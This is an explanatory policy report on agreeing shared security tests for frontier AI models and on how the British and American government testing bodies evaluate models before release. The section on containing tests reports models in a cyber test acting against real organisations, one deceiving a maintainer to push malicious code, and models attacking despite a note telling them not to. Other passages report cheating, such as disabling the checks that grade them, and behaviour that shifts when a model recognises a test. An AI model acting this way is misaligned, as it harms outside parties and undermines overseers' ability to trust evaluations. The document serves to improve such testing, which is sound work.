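# Agreeing on security tests for new frontier AI models, and the part a government centre can play

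## Frontier models, security evaluations and the public bodies that run them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the same model can write software, draft letters and answer questions about chemistry, its developer cannot foresee everything users will try with it. Before releasing such a model, developers run security evaluations, which test whether it could help somebody cause serious harm, for instance through a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards hold against misuse. Safeguards are the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, plus the filters and monitoring a developer puts around it. Each developer designs its own evaluations and decides for itself which results are worrying. Several now say they want common standards, and government centres in the United States and Britain, which already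 test unreleased models, could help establish them.

Testers have to decide again with every generation of models which ones count as frontier. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the early practice of the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing and research body. The institute picked systems that seemed likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It used the computing power that went into training as a rough guide, since models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable. The institute acknowledged that this method could miss dangerous systems, such as a modest model trained heavily in virology. A model can also become more capable after release, because its developer can give it web access or new tools, and outsiders find new ways to get more out of it.

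### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation should start from a path to harm. If the worry is that a model could help an inexperienced person attack a power grid, testers work out which steps would normally stop that person and then check whether the model gets them past those steps. Testers can rarely test the harm itself, so they use stand-in tasks and have to argue that these are good substitutes.

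UK AISI listed several kinds of test. The cheapest are sets of questions that software grades automatically. To test hacking skills, the institute relied heavily on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model uses software tools to find a hidden item in a target computer system. In red teaming, human experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. They come closest to measuring how much the model adds to what people can already do, but they are slow and expensive. The institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from the automated tests alone.

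Elicitation is the effort testers make, through tools, prompts and repeated attempts, to bring out a model's full ability. If they make too little effort, a dangerous model can seem harmless. UK AISI said its own methods had a long way to go before it could claim to match what a determined user might achieve. A threshold is the test result at which a developer or government treats a model as needing extra protection. UK AISI aimed to fix in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome score afterwards.

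### Three meanings of "security"

People in this field use "security" to mean three different things, so a claim that a model "passed its security tests" means little unless the reader knows which one is meant.

Dangerous capability is what the model could do for an attacker if it had no safeguards, so testers want to measure it with the safeguards off. Developers often give the American centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards for this purpose, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

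Resistance to misuse is how hard an attacker must work to get harmful help from the version on sale. To measure it, testers leave the safeguards on and try to defeat them. The two results can conflict. A model with alarming abilities may be reasonable to release if its safeguards are very strong, and so may a weak model with no safeguards.

Protection from theft concerns the company more than the model. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who copies that file can run the model on their own machines. The stolen copy runs without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the thief can retrain it to stop refusing requests, so the results of earlier safeguard tests mostly don't apply to it. Checking this kind of security means examining networks, buildings and staff access, which is closer to a conventional security audit than to anything described above.

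Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Nobody needs to steal these "open-weight" models, and users can easily remove their safeguards, so their capabilities matter most. The American centre has assessed several of them after release, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Governments have set their own limits on what "security" covers. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The American centre's mandate refers to "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Neither description mentions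 the possibility that a model might act against its operators' wishes, although the UK institute had already been testing whether models could act on their own in ways that limit human oversight. Anyone proposing a shared security test would have to decide whether to include this risk.

### Why developers and governments want a shared test

The most obvious reason to agree on security tests is that nobody can compare companies' results without them. Suppose one company reports that its model solved 40 percent of a set of hacking exercises, and a rival reports 60 percent. If the first company allowed one attempt at each exercise and the rival allowed ten, the model with the lower score may be the more capable one. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge."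 Another 2026 NIST report lists testing methods and metrics among the areas where AI standards are urgently needed.

Thresholds also differ, sometimes despite similar wording. In their 2025 safety frameworks, OpenAI and Anthropic both set their biological weapons threshold at roughly the point where a model gives real help to people with little expertise. But each company chose its own tests for whether a model had reached that point and judged the results itself. When one model reportedly crosses the threshold and another does not, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the models or the tests differ.

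Testing and strict safeguards also have commercial costs. The most intensive evaluations UK AISI described can take several weeks, and a company that waits for them launches later. Strict safeguards turn away some legitimate customers, since a biologist or a security engineer asks many of the questions that an attacker would. A less careful rival may avoid these costs, and one argument for a standard that binds both firms is that it would remove the rival's advantage. The strength of that argument depends on how large the costs are compared with what a firm gains by testing anyway, such as customers' trust.

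There are good reasons not to make security tests uniform. UK AISI saw great value in many groups approaching the problem in different ways, and thought the science was too young for an independent evaluation to certify a model as safe. At this stage, the parties could agree on the wrong test, and developers who know the test in advance can train their models to do well on it. Agreeing on how to run and report tests, while allowing different ones, would address much of this worry, but somebody would still have to decide what result is bad enough to require action.

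### The British institute and the American centre

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was the first of these bodies. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in its policy database, traces the institute to a government taskforce of April 2023, which became the AI Safety Institute that November, after an international summit at Bletchley Park. Governments in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore then set up counterparts on its model. UK AISI is a research organisation inside the British government that tests leading systems before their public release and works with the companies to improve them. The minister who changed its name in 2025 said its work would stay the same.

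The American counterpart has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement and technical standards. NIST is not a regulator and cannot keep a product off the market. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the original office studied the risks of AI systems and offered guidance on reducing them.

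On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The centre's tasks changed less than this rhetoric implied, since testing for national security risks stayed near the top of the list and the centre remained in NIST.

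By October 12, 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the centre's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name probably changed because of an order President Trump signed on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order covers all executive agencies and, as Giella (2026) pointed out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, defines the new term by the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. "Super Intelligence" in the centre's name therefore does not have the meaning researchers normally give the word, which is machines that outdo humans.

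The centre's mandate has barely changed. Its current NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. It also writes guidelines on measuring and improving security, and works with other NIST staff to "assist industry to develop voluntary standards". Under this wording, industry writes the standards, in keeping with an American tradition of government supporting standards work led by private bodies.

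The centre's mandate also requires it to assess foreign systems for hidden backdoors, track how the United States is doing against its competitors, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. A company from another country could reasonably question whether such a body is a neutral host for an international standard, though the same duties may reassure American developers.

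The centre is also less firmly established than NIST itself, because it was created by administrative action and a secretary could remake it with a statement. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre's officials were also reporting informally to a White House office by November.

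### Promises, agreements, standards and laws

News reports tend to run together four kinds of arrangement that put very different obligations on a company.

A promise is a company's own public statement of what it will do. The company interprets it and can usually revise it, and the main penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. A statement signed by several companies is still a promise. Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House in September 2026, the same day the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Weeks later, ABC News found that the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies.

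A bilateral testing agreement between one developer and one government centre can settle practical matters that a public promise leaves vague, such as early access to a model. CAISI announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. They can also bring some consistency, since the same team tests many companies' models. But they create no duties for a company that has not signed, and the two parties can change the terms between themselves. NIST said in the same announcement that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit new directives from the commerce secretary.

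A voluntary consensus standard is a technical document that interested parties write together through an open process. Circular A-119, the White House budget office's policy on federal use of standards, requires that process to have a balance of interests, so that no single group dominates, along with fair procedures and a right of appeal. Consensus here means general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity, and participants must consider objections and try to resolve them. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes standards used worldwide, adds that no important group with an interest in the standard should remain in sustained opposition on a substantial issue.

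That last condition could matter a good deal for frontier AI. In an industry with thousands of manufacturers, the rest can outvote one stubborn firm, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and any one of them might plausibly count as an important part of the interests concerned. The small number of organisations also makes balance difficult, since most of the people who know how to test these models work for the companies that sell them or for the few public bodies described above.

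Government guidance differs from a consensus standard, though the two are easy to confuse, because the agency decides the final text and does not need commenters to agree. NIST, for example, is taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft from CAISSI about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. Such a document may later contribute to a standard. Companies adopt a finished standard by choice, or because a customer's contract or a law requires it.

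A legal duty applies whether or not the company agrees, and a public authority can punish a breach. American carmakers have such duties. Federal researchers crash-test cars, publish their findings and set national safety standards, which ABC News contrasted with the situation in AI. Frontier AI developers do have some legal duties. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. A legislature can impose this requirement without knowing what the protocols are, but others then have to agree on them.

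## What a shared security test has to specify

Two teams can test the same model, make no mistakes, and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. They may have assumed different attackers, set different tasks, tested different versions of the model or allowed it a different number of tries. A shared test has to specify those choices in advance, along with how to score the answers, what score calls for action, how to stop the model from doing damage during the test, and what to publish afterwards.

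### The threat and the tasks

A threat description should specify who the attacker is and what they are trying to do. A model that adds nothing to what a trained virologist knows may help a first-year student a good deal, so two teams can draw opposite conclusions from the same answers if one has the virologist in mind and the other the student. The choice of attacker also affects which prompts to use. For tests concerned with inexperienced attackers, the AI Security Institute suggested taking prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems, because an expert's prompts could get help from the model that a beginner's never would. The institute also found that performance could vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

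Testers then choose tasks to stand in for the harm, and this choice alone can decide the result. Leading models were already beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) checked whether that skill helped beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

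Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without them (6.6%). With so few finishers, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

Other analyses of the same trial suggest that the models helped more. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers counted only people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. After seeing the results, the researchers added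 a pooled estimate, which showed a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, though the plausible range included no gain.

So one honest tester could report no uplift while another reported a modest one. Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure beforehand, which is why their headline result is the disappointing 5.2%. A shared test should also have its main measure registered in advance. It would need repeating often, since we can learn little from a trial of mid-2025 models about how much the models of late 2026 would help.

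### The version tested and the effort put into it

A model's commercial name does not identify it precisely enough for a test. Developers keep adjusting a model up to its release and sometimes afterwards. The same model can also produce materially different results depending on which company hosts it, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from public testing bodies in nine countries and the European Union. A host might compress the model's weights to save computing power, or limit how much text the model can take in at once. A tester who unknowingly gets a degraded copy will underestimate the model. The network recommends a small trial run first, to check that the scores roughly match those that the developer or other testers have published.

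Safeguards matter even more. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 50 hacking tasks. A tester who counts refusals as failures cannot report more than 40%, however skilled the model is. Another tester, using a version without the refusals, might report 80%. Both numbers may be worth knowing, but a standard has to specify which one to report.

Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers, for instance, usually improves its results but always takes more computing. Giving every model identical prompts can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. The network's answer is to hold the scoring constant across models and to let prompts vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. That seems right for a security test, but if a team spends three weeks on one model and three days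 on another, the results will partly reflect the difference in effort. A shared test could deal with this by fixing the amount of staff time and computing for each model.

If testers tune their prompts until a model does well on a set of tasks, and then report its score on those same tasks, the score will be too high. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping the rest unseen for the final score.

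### Attempts, scoring and chance

The number of attempts can matter more than any of this. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt. With one attempt per task, it will score about 20%. If the testers allow ten attempts and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds, a rule known as pass@10, the chance of failing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the expected score is about 89%.

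If the threshold is 50%, this model falls far short with one attempt and far exceeds it with ten. It needs four attempts to pass, scoring 49% with three and 59% with four. A tester who cares about reliability might instead count a task only when the model solves it in at least three of five attempts. By that rule, the same model scores about 6%.

A model could also score 20% by always solving the same ten of the fifty tasks and never solving the other forty, in which case extra attempts would not raise its score. Most models presumably fall somewhere in between. No formula can therefore convert a one-attempt score into a ten-attempt score, and a laboratory that wants to compare its result with another's has to run the extra attempts.

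The right number of attempts depends on the threat. Somebody trying to break into a computer usually learns quickly whether an attempt has worked and needs only more computing to try again, so it makes sense to allow many attempts. But somebody growing cells may wait days to find out that a step failed, and each failure uses up materials.

Chance adds a further margin of error. If a model's true success rate is p and the test has n tasks with one attempt at each, the 95% interval around its score is about ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 50 tasks and a score near 50%, the interval is ±14 percentage points, so a model that scores 50% could easily have a true rate of 40% or 60%. Halving the interval takes four times as many tasks, and good security tasks are expensive to write. If a team with 50 tasks follows the advice about tuning and keeps only 20 to 30% of them for the final score, it has 10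 to 15 left, and the interval grows to between ±25 and ±31 points. The network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks is what usually matters.

This calculation treats the 50 tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool. NIST AI 800-3, a statistical report published in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Running the same 50 tasks repeatedly gives a precise estimate of how well the model does on those 50. It cannot remove the uncertainty about tasks the testers never wrote, and an attacker is unlikely to attempt only the tasks on their list. Two laboratories could therefore publish the same score with very different margins of error, both correctly calculated.

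A shared test also has to specify what counts as a success. Software can check whether a model found a hidden file, but a long written answer needs a judge, which is now often another AI model working from a list of marking criteria. The network advises checking a sample of the AI judge's marks against human marks. Cheating is harder to deal with. Models sometimes look up the answers online, find a solution file that someone left in the test environment, or switch off the check that would have failed them. A strict tester will throw out those runs, but someone testing hacking ability might reasonably keep some of them, since finding an unguarded way in is a large part of hacking.

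### Where companies set their thresholds

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The developers agree fairly well on which risks to cover. Eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks or malware. Six cover models that could speed up AI research itself. Only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's policies include manipulation or persuasion.

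They agree much less about how much ability is too much, and only nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. The table compares five thresholds for biological and similar weapons as of December 2025. Where a company had several levels, the table gives one at which a model helps non-experts.

| Developer | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do | Comparison named in the definition |
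|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | None |
| OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Attackers with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
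| Microsoft | People with some scientific education | Develop and deliver a known threat | None |
| G42 | A person with only introductory biology | Develop a biological weapon | None |

Suppose a model can guide a student through making a dangerous agent but cannot help the student spread it. The model might cross OpenAI's threshold, which concerns creating the threat, but not Anthropic's, which also requires help with deployment.

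The last column may matter more as models improve. Comparing a new model with the tools of 2021 counts everything AI has added since then, while comparing it with what people can already use today, including models they can download for free, counts only what the new model adds. A model no better than its competitors would look dangerous on the first comparison and harmless on the second. A company could defend either choice. A fixed baseline stops the industry from reaching disaster through a series of steps that each look too small to matter, and a current baseline shows a company whether holding back this particular model would make any difference.

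Most of the definitions also depend on words such as "significant" or "meaningful", which leave much to judgement. Microsoft said it chose qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while the science is young. The policies of xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks. So far, the law has not required developers to use one kind or the other. California requires large developers to publish their thresholds but lets them set the levels. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "measurable" risk tiers but does not specify how to measure them. The US government has its own threshold for cyber capability, but it is classified.

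A numerical threshold still needs a rule for doubtful cases. Suppose the threshold on the 50-task test is 50%. A cautious regulator might act unless the test shows with 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold, so a score of 38% would be enough to trigger action. A company that wants equally strong evidence that the model is above the threshold would wait for 64%. Between those two scores, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. I expect this to be one of the harder things to negotiate, because it determines who bears the risk when the result is uncertain.

 

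### Containing the test

A test of hacking ability gives a capable model a hard goal, hacking tools and often weakened safeguards. In July 2026, a test of this kind at UK AISI reached people outside it. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran hacking exercises on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. They had left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and used deception to win approval for it. The project's maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

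The models used the internet connection that the testers had given them and did not break out of anything. General network monitoring took up to three days to detect the activity. Nobody had told the models to leave outside systems alone. In some runs the institute had also set up the task wrongly, so that it appeared to have no permitted solution. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a similar failure at a private company that tests models for leading developers. Somebody had left internet access on by accident, and some models took offensive actions in the real world.

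Clearer instructions would probably help, but testers cannot rely on them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation and added a note telling Mythos 5 not to attack. The model attacked anyway in 3 of 25 runs. This figure may overstate the problem, because the note was in a summary of the model's earlier work, where testers would not normally put an instruction.

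UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By October 1 it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring of tests, and resumed most of its work (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

A shared standard should cover containment because it affects test scores as well as safety. A model with internet access can download tools that a real attacker would have, but it can also look up the answers. Without access, it may fail tasks that it could complete outside the test. If one laboratory uses tighter controls than another, it may report lower scores for the same model and make it look safer. A standard could specify which outside systems a model may reach, who watches the test and who has the authority to stop it.

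### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in government tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations assess how a model chooses to behave, whereas most security tests assess what it can do. Suspicion is a more obvious problem for alignment evaluations, because a model can behave well when it thinks it is being tested. It could also affect capability tests if a model held back its ability.

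A model that often suspects it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. Anthropic has tried to get closer to measuring the effect on behaviour by examining a model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test shaped a particular choice. It found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little idea of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

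*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simple experiment which suggests that what a model is told about a test can greatly change its behaviour. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used one test environment, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, two laboratories testing Fable 5.2 could have reported very different rates of cheating if only one had included that sentence in its instructions.

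Testers also have to decide how to treat runs in which a model says it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of some of their results because it recognised the simulation too often. They still advised testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says nothing is real, since Mythos 5 had made that claim about real people. Good behaviour from a suspicious model is weaker evidence, because the suspicion may have caused it.

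Testers cannot solve this problem by asking the model what it would do. In the same simulations, six of the seven models tested often continued an attack in situations where, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. A tester who relied on those answers would have been wrongly reassured.

Models might be less likely to recognise more realistic tests as tests, but such tests are difficult to build. The AI Security Institute once put an agent in an environment with almost no access to outside networks and asked it to find out what it could. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the full name of the person running it and pieced together a timeline of the institute's research. Some of the clues came from names that staff had left in network settings. A containment standard could at least include a check for identifying details like these.

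### What testers should report

NIST has been writing guidance on much of this, although most of it is still in draft. Its main document for testers, AI 800-2, came out as a first public draft in January 2026 and covers automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that software grades. It describes how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. The international network was still citing that first draft in July. In August another NIST draft, AI 200-2, introduced *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own assessments. NIST's November draft on measuring how much AI helps people, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is numbered SP 2400-801, outside the AI 800 series.

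The network built its guidance on AI 800-2 and sets out in practical detail what testers should write down:

- what the test is meant to measure, and what it leaves out
- the exact version of the model, who hosted it, and whether its safeguards were on
- the prompts, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the scoring rule
- the settings that the testers tried and rejected, with their reasons
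- the margin of error
- any sign that the model cheated or recognised the test

It also tells testers to keep full logs of what the model received and produced. With this information, a second laboratory could usually work out why its score differed, even if it could not say whose choices were better.

The reported rate of out-of-scope actions in the July incident depended on which models were counted. UK AISI reported them in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, across all seven models. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) gave the figure for Mythos 5 alone, which was 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Both figures are correct, but readers would judge the risk differently depending on which one they saw.

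Government testers already follow some of this advice. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of a Chinese model, showed 95% intervals around scores on a benchmark that measures how well models write working attacks for known software flaws. Readers could see which differences between models might be due to chance.

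The guidance has a large gap for security testing. The network's document leaves out attempts to break safeguards, studies of human uplift and most of the problems specific to testing agents, and these kinds of testing come closest to real misuse. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it offers no help with thresholds. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on AI 800-2 from Princeton, argued that NIST should ask testers to measure reliability as well as accuracy. That would be useful for security, because a model that succeeds once in ten tries poses a different threat from one that succeeds every time.

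### Secret questions and public methods

Testers should publish nearly everything about their method but keep the test questions private. If the questions leak, they can end up in the next model's training data, sometimes by accident. The model may then recall the answers, and its score will overstate what it can do on new problems. A developer that wanted a low score could instead train its model to refuse or fail those questions while leaving the underlying ability intact. In biology and hacking, publishing a good question with its answer could also teach an attacker something.

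Publishing a test's method carries much less risk than publishing its questions. The method might state that a model gets ten attempts, or that success means taking control of a simulated network, but this does not show a model how to take control. Other scientists need the method to find mistakes and to repeat the test with their own questions. Companies need it too, since few would accept the result of a test whose rules they could not examine.

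PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary NIST programme, launched in July 2026, that tests models on data they cannot have seen in advance. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text. It does not test for dangerous capabilities, but the same arrangement could work for such tests.

If the test questions are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether they are any good. A standard might therefore let independent experts inspect them in confidence, and allow retired questions to be published unless they are dangerous. The questions can also leak during the test itself. When a developer runs the model on its own computers, every question passes through them, and the developer could keep a copy. Testers then need either a promise that the developer will delete the questions or a way to run the model on machines the developer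 does not control.

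## How a government centre tests a model before release

No law requires American developers to let the government test their unreleased models, but they have agreed to. One example is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The American centre (then called CAISI) and UK AISI both tested it. OpenAI described their work, and a step that went wrong, in the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.

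### The agreement

On August 29, 2024, the American centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the centre would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

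On May 5, 2026, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of American developers with announced agreements to five. A spokesperson said at the time that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The administration did not disclose the details of these agreements, but slides that NIST (2026) prepared for an advisory committee in March give some idea of the usual terms. The centre gets "privileged access" to models before and after release. It shares its results confidentially with the company, so that the company can improve its safeguards and the centre can improve its tests. The company also waives its terms of service so that testers can try to break its safeguards.

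Neither the slides nor the announcements mention a minimum period of notice, a duty to fix faults or a right to delay a release. The unpublished texts may cover some of this, but NIST described the changes that companies make afterwards as "voluntary product improvements". As far as outsiders can tell, the company decides whether to sign, which models to hand over and how long before launch.

Testing before release probably depends on confidentiality, since few companies would hand over an unreleased model if their rivals could then read about its weaknesses. But confidentiality also means that the public mostly learns what the company chooses to put in its system card.

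### The testers

The centre borrows experts from the rest of the government, because computer scientists who can write a hacking exercise may not know which steps in making a biological weapon are hard. It does this through a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS, which it set up in November 2024 and chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

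The members develop tests together and help run them. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, specialists from the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency helped the American team with the hacking tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

According to NIST's slides, TRAINS also passes its findings to national security agencies for use in their own work. This could make some developers uneasy, because the NSA both protects American computer systems and spies on foreign ones, and a detailed report on how well a model finds software flaws would help with both. A company with many foreign customers might want to know who receives such a report.

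The 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings, which some tests need because a good question about nuclear weapons can contain secrets. Anthropic built a filter against nuclear misuse with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American nuclear arsenal. The company now uses the filter and planned to share its approach with other developers through an industry body. Classified testing can make faults harder to fix, however. If the engineers who must fix a fault lack security clearances, the centre may be able to tell them that the model failed but not show them the answer that caused concern.

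Hiring from the AI companies can cause trouble for the centre. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted four days as its director in 2026. White House officials had raised concerns about his ties to Anthropic, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The centre also has separate agreements with outside research groups such as METR, RAND and SecureBio, some of which give it access to private benchmarks it can use in testing.

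### Access to the model

OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI two versions of GPT-5.5. One was representative of the version it planned to launch, and the other refused fewer hacking requests. CAISI's experts probed the first version by hand and switched to the second when the first refused a request.

Testers need much more than this to examine safeguards thoroughly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access that the company gave UK AISI that year. The testers could see unreleased prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off individual protections so that the testers could examine the others separately. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have kept interrupting them. Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI similar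 access. Their testers could see the scores that Anthropic's filters assigned to each attempt, so they could tell when an attack was getting closer to succeeding.

Ordinary attackers have none of this help. OpenAI pointed out that a fault testers found with it may therefore be hard for anyone else to find. Such a discovery can make a product look more dangerous than it is. But the same access also makes a clean result more convincing. If experts who can see the filter's scores and read its rules cannot get past it, someone with an ordinary account probably can't either.

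Testers can also receive a copy of the model that doesn't show its full abilities. The version of o1 that the two institutes tested had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. They adjusted their own software to help it recover from errors, but warned in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. This problem is hard to avoid because testers need time to work, and an early copy may differ from the final product. Waiting for a more accurate copy may leave the company no time to fix what they find.

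The institutes had limited time to test o1, so they described their findings as preliminary. A company can also refuse access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in 2026.

### The tests

The two institutes tested o1 separately and got different impressions of its hacking ability. The American team gave it 40 publicly available exercises. It solved 45%, while the best older model in the comparison solved 35%. The British team used 47 exercises, most of them private. On those at "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36%, while the best older model solved 46%.

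Taken alone, the American result suggested that o1 was the best hacker of the group, and the British result the opposite. o1's lead in the American test was four exercises out of 40, and the institutes warned that small differences might be due to chance. The one specific improvement they found was that o1 solved three cryptography exercises that none of the other models could. Overall, they judged o1 roughly level with existing models.

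Models were far more capable by the time of GPT-5.5, but their results were still hard to rank. On UK AISI's hardest short hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% within five attempts, with a margin of error of 12.9 points, and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, with a margin of 19.8 points. These percentages would fit a set of only 21 tasks, with GPT-5.5 solving 19 and GPT-5.4 solving 15. UK AISI called GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on its short tasks but said its lead was within the margin of error.

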